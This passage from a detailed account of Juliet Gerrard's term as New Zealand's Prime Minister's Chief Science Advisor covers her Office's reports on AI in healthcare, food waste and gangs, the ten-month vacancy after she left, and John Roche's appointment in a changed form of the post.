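Liability is less settled. One principle allows a health organisation to require doctors to use AI once audits show that it is more accurate than people and no more biased. Another holds practitioners liable for decisions they make with AI advice. A doctor could therefore be liable for the mistakes of a tool they were required to use. The report also raised the question of what should happen when staff ignore AI advice that turns out to be correct. It left these questions to a future framework, which it recommended creating.

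The report supports regulating AI by the risk of each use, with stricter rules for a diagnostic tool than for a booking system. In 2023 the main law was the new Therapeutic Products Act, due to take effect in September 2026. It would have treated some health software as a medical device and created a regulator to check its safety, quality and performance. The Act did not cover ethics, and it covered only some uses of AI in healthcare. Within the public system, Whittaker's group at Health New Zealand reviewed proposals against a checklist that covered who had built a tool, how they had tested it and who would be accountable for it.

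AI tools need monitoring after approval, because a tool that works well in one hospital may fail in another. The report follows Enrico Coiera, an Australian researcher, in dividing AI development into three stages: collecting data, building and testing a model, and the "last mile" of putting it to routine use. It says that in this last stage staff should be able to report errors to regulators and developers, who would then investigate. Health New Zealand already asked developers for a monitoring plan in its checklist, and was working on a separate checklist for reviewing tools after their introduction.

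### Health data and inequity

Some of New Zealand's health data collections, such as the mammograms, were excellent, but the former district health boards had used different record systems, and parts of the health sector still worked on paper. Developers told the Office that data were complicated to access. One possible solution was federated learning, in which each hospital trains a model on its own records and shares only what the model has learned. The report also suggested "dynamic consent", which would let patients change their minds about how others use their data.

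One much stricter principle would bar any system outside New Zealand law from storing or processing New Zealanders' health data. This would protect patients but make many overseas AI products harder to use, and the report acknowledges that New Zealand had limited computing capacity of its own. It recommends that officials work out what domestic storage and computing would require.

The clearest example of bias is a tool that the report did not count as AI, although its definition of predictive AI includes simple statistical methods like the one the tool used. During the Omicron wave of Covid-19, Auckland health teams faced thousands of cases a day. To help decide whom to treat first, they used a formula with 13 variables to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalisation or death. But its developers had built it partly from records of hospital visits, so people who struggled to get care were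 under-represented. The teams compensated by also giving priority to Māori and Pacific people, disabled people, people in deprived areas and those without a regular GP. Some clinicians still preferred their own judgement to the score.

AI can also expose bias in existing practice. In the United States, disadvantaged patients report more knee pain than their X-rays seem to explain. Doctors grade those X-rays by criteria developed decades ago in white British populations. Researchers trained a model on a more diverse group of patients, and it detected features in the images that accounted for more of the difference in pain. At least part of the cause was in the knee, but the standard grading had missed it.

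The report recommended assessing every AI tool for equity and bias before New Zealand's public health system launched it, and checking it regularly afterwards. Both steps would depend on accurate ethnicity records, but one study had estimated that health and disability data undercounted Māori by about 16 per cent. Such errors could make a tool less accurate for Māori and hide the problem from auditors.

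### Obligations to Māori

The first four principles concern Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. They describe Māori data as a taonga (treasure) subject to Māori data sovereignty, which means that Māori have rights over the collection, ownership and use of data about them. These rights belong to families and tribes as well as individuals, whereas health privacy rules focus on the individual. Some people told the Office that even anonymous data have a whakapapa, or genealogy, and need handling according to Māori custom.

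The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates alleged breaches of Te Tiriti, had found that data could be a taonga but did not decide that all Māori data were. It also found that the Crown had breached Te Tiriti by failing to address persistent inequities in Māori health. Many of those consulted felt strongly that the health system should not adopt AI unless it would clearly improve outcomes for Māori.

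The principles call for Māori leadership and decision-making in every AI system, from conception to monitoring. That is feasible for a tool developed in New Zealand, but much harder for one that a hospital buys from an American company. The report does not resolve this. It describes proposing solutions on behalf of Māori as beyond its mandate, and recommends that the government work them out with Māori as partners.

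### Reception and later changes

On 11 April 2024 the Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor and the Ministry of Health held a workshop in Wellington for the panel, officials, researchers and businesses. According to the Office, a digital avatar called Dr Jade summarised the report and took questions. Soul Machines, an Auckland company featured in another of the case studies, had made the avatar. Carolle (2024) noted in *AI in Healthcare report in the media*, on the Office's website, that the National Business Review cited the report that month on the potential benefits of AI.

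Town (2024) wrote in *My View*, an article for a health technology news site, that the workshop's conclusions would help shape the next steps and that work with Health New Zealand would continue. He did not commit the ministry to any recommendation. The Office reported that an OECD expert group on AI and health was using the story about Jade, but did not say how.

By June 2024, after six months, the Ministry of Health had not formally responded, even though the AI report had a well-placed supporter in Town, who was both co-chair and ministry advisor. The responses on plastics and fishing had both taken longer, but the Office was also still waiting for the same ministry to respond to an earlier report on antimicrobial resistance.

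Two of the institutions in the report's plans were scrapped in 2024. In the middle of the year, the government abolished the Māori Health Authority, which the report had named as a possible leader or partner for several recommendations. At the end of the year, Parliament repealed the Therapeutic Products Act before it took effect, so the regulator that was to assess medical software under it never began work.

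### Gerrard's own views on AI

Gerrard's documented work on AI mostly concerns healthcare. In their foreword to the healthcare report, she and Town hoped it would help decision-makers find a way for technology "to support human care". She later called the report "an important stepping stone" towards a health system fit for the future. Her Office also published an overview of how other countries were regulating AI, and a 2023 report on young people and misinformation that looked at the technologies that shape life online. In describing the misinformation report, the Office warned that AI tools were helping misleading information spread. The healthcare project excluded existential threats from its scope, but this does not show how seriously Gerrard took them.

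When Morton asked her in June 2024 which science issues were most pressing for New Zealanders, she named AI alongside adaptation to climate change, resilience to natural hazards and the safety of drinking water. She said all four would have important consequences in the near to medium term and needed sound evidence.

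## The end of her term and the vacant post

Christopher Luxon became Prime Minister on 27 November 2023, leading a coalition of his National Party, ACT and New Zealand First. Gerrard wrote to him that day to summarise her work programme. Murray later requested the letter under the Official Information Act (Murray, 2024, *Copies of documents received*). Luxon had inherited most of the programme. Hipkins had asked for the AI report, and the Office had started a food waste series under Ardern. Gerrard's term had seven months left, and Luxon appears to have commissioned no major report of his own.

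He still praised her work. In his message for the 2024 annual report, less than four weeks before the post fell vacant, he thanked Gerrard for an "outstanding contribution" and wrote that her post played a key role for him in getting evidence to policymakers. Such messages are a courtesy, but he did describe the post as something he used.

### The food waste reports

The food waste series began in 2022 with a report on the scale of the problem and another on food rescue, the collection of surplus food for people who need it. The third report, *Beyond the bin*, came out in February 2024 and covered ways of getting value from waste, such as turning by-products into new foods and inedible scraps into compost. In the fourth, on prevention, the Office looked at wasting less on farms, relaxing the standards for how produce looks, and printing fewer best-before dates. A summary report then gathered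 the recommendations under the goal of halving food waste. Almost 500 people joined the reference group, compared with just over 100 for AI in healthcare.

The Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor credits the earlier reports with influencing funding for food rescue organisations and tax relief for businesses that donate food. Inland Revenue lists the tax relief among its measures for emergency events, so the reports were probably not the only reason. The Office expected a formal government response after the summary's launch, which it had planned for 27 July, almost four weeks after Gerrard's last day.

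### The gangs report and coalition policy

In October 2024, RNZ reported in *Government not filling chief science advisor role 'concerning'* (2024) that past advice from prime ministers' science advisors on gangs, prisons and boot camps conflicted with several coalition policies. Some of that advice predates Gerrard, such as Gluckman's 2018 report on the rising prison population. The gangs report is a better guide to whether her own Office's advice conflicted with those policies.

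Ian Lambie, the chief science advisor for the justice sector, and Tracey McIntosh of the Ministry of Social Development drew up *Toward an understanding of Aotearoa New Zealand's adult gang environment* (2023), which the Office published in June. The 131-page report covers the harm gangs do to others, the harm others do to them, and harm within gang communities. Summarising its findings in The New Zealand Herald (2023), Peter Davis wrote that some gangs had become sophisticated businesses, while older gang communities were more like whānau (extended families) with shared ancestry. The difference matters because a child born into a gang, unlike a recruit to a drug business, did not choose to join, and a mother who wants to get that child out may have to leave her own relatives.

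Gerrard told RNZ (2023) that the country needed to tackle organised crime, and that the question was which laws to use. She said history suggested that existing laws worked better than gang-specific ones, and that a zero-tolerance approach risked fuelling gang membership in the long term. She added that many experts thought it more effective to focus on gang members' offending "rather than the jackets they are wearing".

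The coalition's Gangs Act 2024 made it an offence to display gang patches and other insignia in public, let police disperse gatherings of gang members, and let courts forbid some offenders to associate with one another. Gerrard had said that gang-specific laws like these worked less well, so the claim of a conflict is correct on this subject.

National did have reasons to act. *Mongrel Mobs?*, an essay critical of the crackdown, cites April 2023 police figures of 8,875 gang members, up 10 per cent in under a year. Supporters of the patch ban also wanted to stop gangs intimidating bystanders, and a patch can intimidate people even if its wearer commits no other crime.

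It is harder to show that the gangs report harmed the Office. Lambie and McIntosh finished it under Hipkins, more than three months before the election, so they were not criticising Luxon's government. Luxon left it out of his message in the annual report, but he was mainly discussing the year's work, and it had come out two days before that year began.

The Office's advice on gene technology suited the coalition. National's 2023 election policy, *Harnessing Biotech*, cited a briefing on gene editing that the Office had written for Ardern in 2019. Revel Drummond, a researcher on a fellowship at the Office, was then studying how to replace New Zealand's very restrictive 1996 law with rules proportionate to risk. His work contributed to the new government's review of the legislation.

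### Parting comments

Gerrard had kept out of arguments about science funding for six years, but she said a little more in her exit interview with Morton. She called it "very disappointing" to lose the National Science Challenges, decade-long research programmes that were ending without a replacement, and to see signs of further cuts in future budgets. She wanted the government to finish its review of the science system quickly and set a direction that would outlast political cycles. That same month, the Department of Conservation had eliminated the job of its science advisor, Michael Bunce, in a cost-cutting restructure.

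She was more positive about gene editing, encouraged that the government had made it a priority, and thought the public conversation had become more nuanced. Like many other scientists, she thought an overhaul of the rules was long overdue. She promised whoever succeeded her "plenty of clean air" and advised them to build relationships with other researchers, because nobody could predict which subject would come up next.

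### Ten months without an advisor

This time DPMC advertised the post, and applications closed on 11 February 2024. In the notice, which is among papers it later released, DPMC asked for a strong research record, the ability to command respect in the media and at senior levels of government, and eligibility for a Top Secret clearance. It offered the job in the same form as Gerrard had held it.

Officials were still planning on that basis two months before she left. On 29 April Hayden Glass, of DPMC's Policy Advisory Group, sent a colleague the terms of reference to revise and guessed that the changes would mostly concern the Forum. A briefing dated 6 May was titled "Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor Appointment". But when Gerrard left on 30 June, there was no successor.

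By September the plan had changed. On the 12th Glass circulated "updated lines for the PMCSA gap", which were answers for officials to give when asked about the empty post. Officials were to say that the government thought it prudent to wait for the Science System Advisory Group and then settle its own response, and that the old structure "may not be the right fit" with a new approach. MBIE had commissioned the group, chaired by Gluckman, to review the whole science system. He was due to deliver preliminary advice in June and final recommendations in October, but both reports were late.

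Gluckman evidently thought the matter should not be left unresolved. On 10 October he sent Glass a note for Luxon about the role of a chief science advisor. Eleven days later he sent a file with the same name to another official, copying in Glass, with the subject line "Can you make sure this gets to PM".

Also in October, the NZ Herald reported that the government had made an appointment and then abandoned it, according to RNZ's *Scientists concerned about delays to critical report* (2024). That account would fit the title of the May briefing. The Prime Minister's office did not confirm it and, when RNZ asked about the post, repeated that an appointment would follow the review. On 1 November an update to the Office's website confirmed that no staff remained. The site had become an archive of 15 years' work by Gluckman, Gerrard and their teams.

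In December a spokesperson for Luxon told RNZ (2024) that the findings and any appointment would come in the new year. The government published Gluckman's first report on 23 January 2025, along with plans to merge the Crown research institutes, but named no advisor. The next day a spokesperson for Shane Reti, the incoming science minister, promised an appointment "shortly", as RNZ reported in *Pivotal role of Chief Science Advisor to be filled 'shortly'* (2025). Luxon announced John Roche's appointment on 6 May, 310 days after Gerrard's term ended.

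### Why it took so long

Simon Kingham, chief science advisor at the Ministry of Transport until May 2024, told RNZ that the government might be stalling because it disliked the advice it was getting. "If you're not going to listen to science, don't have science advisors", he said. His examples came mostly from transport, where ministers had reversed speed reductions and put new roads ahead of cycling and walking, but he also mentioned smoking, gun laws and the environment. He did not think the coalition parties could honestly claim to be basing decisions on data and evidence, as they had promised in their agreement.

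RNZ also reported that the government had cut the Office's budget by $500,000. MBIE had been contributing the same amount each year, so the ministry may have withdrawn its share. The cut would have removed more than a third of the Office's income and made it difficult to keep the same team, whoever was in charge.

The official reason for waiting, a review of the whole system, is plausible but incomplete. The review might well have changed the post, and it did. With Gluckman's first report due in June, a short pause would have done little harm. But the review does not explain why nobody filled in during the delay, or why Luxon took more than three months to name someone after the first report was out. Troy Baisden, co-president of the New Zealand Association of Scientists, feared what would happen if another crisis came in the meantime. He pointed out that the advisor also managed the flow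 of information from the science advisors in ministries, whose numbers were shrinking.

None of this shows that Luxon was punishing the Office for its advice. Kingham offered his explanation as a possibility and said in the same interview that he understood the Prime Minister wanted an advisor. DPMC's papers contain no complaint about Gerrard's work, though officials withheld parts of them. The end of her term had always been known, and low priority accounts for most of the delay, as Lucy Stewart, Baisden's fellow co-president, said when the wait was over.

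### Roche and the new form of the post

Roche grew up on a dairy farm in Ireland and has a doctorate in animal nutrition. He was principal scientist for animal science at DairyNZ, an industry body, before he became chief science advisor at the Ministry for Primary Industries in 2018. There he led the scientific advice on *Mycoplasma bovis*, a cattle disease that New Zealand set out to eliminate. He had also been a member of Gerrard's Forum. Burke (2025), in *Top ag scientist to advise PM*, credits him with more than 150 scientific articles and book chapters.

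MBIE nominated Roche for the Prime Minister's Science, Innovation and Technology Advisory Council, which the government was setting up. DPMC explained in 2025 that the government chose him as Chief Science Advisor from among the successful council nominees because Gluckman's group had recommended links between the council and the advisor. That explanation included no role for the people who had applied in February 2024. DPMC withheld its discussions of Roche's merits.

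| | Gerrard, 2018–2024 | Roche, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | University of Auckland | Ministry for Primary Industries |
| Time | Four days a week | Part-time, alongside his ministry job |
| Appointment | Cabinet, for three-year terms | Secondment agreed with the heads of two departments |
| Base | The university | DPMC |
| Science funding | Stayed out of it | Deputy chair of the council that advises on it |
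| Broad public reports | A large part of the job | Not part of the job "as yet" (August 2025) |

The funding row shows the largest change, since Roche helps lead a council that exists to advise the government on how to spend its research money. Luxon wanted the council to say which areas "aren't delivering value" and might need to lose priority. In June 2026 the government published a ten-year science investment plan that drew on the council's advice. According to the New Zealand Government's *New Science Investment Plan to drive economic growth and prosperity* (2026), the plan will gradually move $122 million towards advanced technologies without changing total funding.

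Gluckman told RNZ that his group had recommended that the Chief Science Advisor chair the council. The government instead made the science minister chair and Roche deputy chair. Besides Roche and Gluckman, Luxon appointed the founder of a company that makes cattle-monitoring collars, an executive from the dairy company Fonterra, the chief executive of an electricity company, and Merryn Tawhai, a bioengineer who studies the lungs.

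In the Science Media Centre's *New Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor and Council revealed*, Stewart called Roche "an unexceptionable choice" but objected that half the council's members had a background in dairy, which is correct if the minister is not counted. She and the directors of Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga, a Māori research centre, noted that the council's terms of reference had called for expertise in Māori knowledge, but they could not find any among the members.

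### Arguments about independence

Roche told 1News that his advice was "independent of thought" but also "considerate of the drivers of the day". He thinks scientists outside government tend to concentrate on their own specialty, while an advisor has to gather evidence from several fields and apply it to the decision at hand. As a criticism of Gerrard, this is weak, because her expert panels existed to bring different fields together. His point about access is stronger, because Gerrard's own staff had found that plastics policy moved faster when they kept in steady contact with officials, and someone inside DPMC can do that every day. Public servants are also legally required to give ministers free and frank advice.

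The objections concern Roche's continuing part-time work for a ministry whose job includes promoting farming, since the Prime Minister may need advice on subjects where farming and the environment conflict, such as water quality. Baisden considered him "an obvious and excellent choice" but questioned the ministry's record on these subjects while Roche was its science advisor. For example, he thought officials had hidden the flaws in Overseer, a model that links farming practice to pollution, instead of fixing them. He found it hard to tell whether Roche was better at "evidence-based policy making or policy-based evidence making".

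Whether advice is published matters more here than who employs the advisor, because outsiders can't check whether private advice was frank. The gangs report is public, so anyone can compare it with the Gangs Act and see where the government departed from the advice. Roche told 1News that the science reforms were his main focus for now, and that the Prime Minister might ask for other things once they were in place.

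The old arrangement also had a weakness. Gerrard's university job protected her, but her Office closed within about four months of her departure. A post inside DPMC might be easier to maintain between holders, although Roche holds it on a personal secondment that could also lapse.

### After the 2026 election

In the days before New Zealand's election on 7 November 2026, DPMC still listed Roche as Chief Science Advisor, and the post kept the form Luxon had given it. The parties' plans for science were hard to compare. Almeida (2026) put 12 questions to them for the Science Media Centre in *2026 Election Q&A*, but National missed the deadline and ACT declined to take part.

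Reuters reported in *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) that the coalition won 65 seats, one short of a majority. To stay in power, Luxon needed the support of Opportunity, a centrist party he had promised not to work with. Chapman (2026) reported in *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations* that he was still negotiating on 1 December. In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a new government was unlikely before the new year. Until one forms, Luxon remains caretaker prime minister, and any decision to change the post again will probably have to wait.

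### Gerrard since 2024

Gerrard told Morton that she had no plans to start a think tank or go back to biochemistry. The University of Auckland gave her research and study leave to reflect on her time in the job. She was still on the board of Te Papa, the national museum, and had taken on a handful of advisory roles. By late 2025 she was on the advisory board of Te Pūnaha Matatini, the research centre known for its Covid-19 modelling. She had returned to academic life at Auckland and was shifting her work towards the relationship between research and policy.
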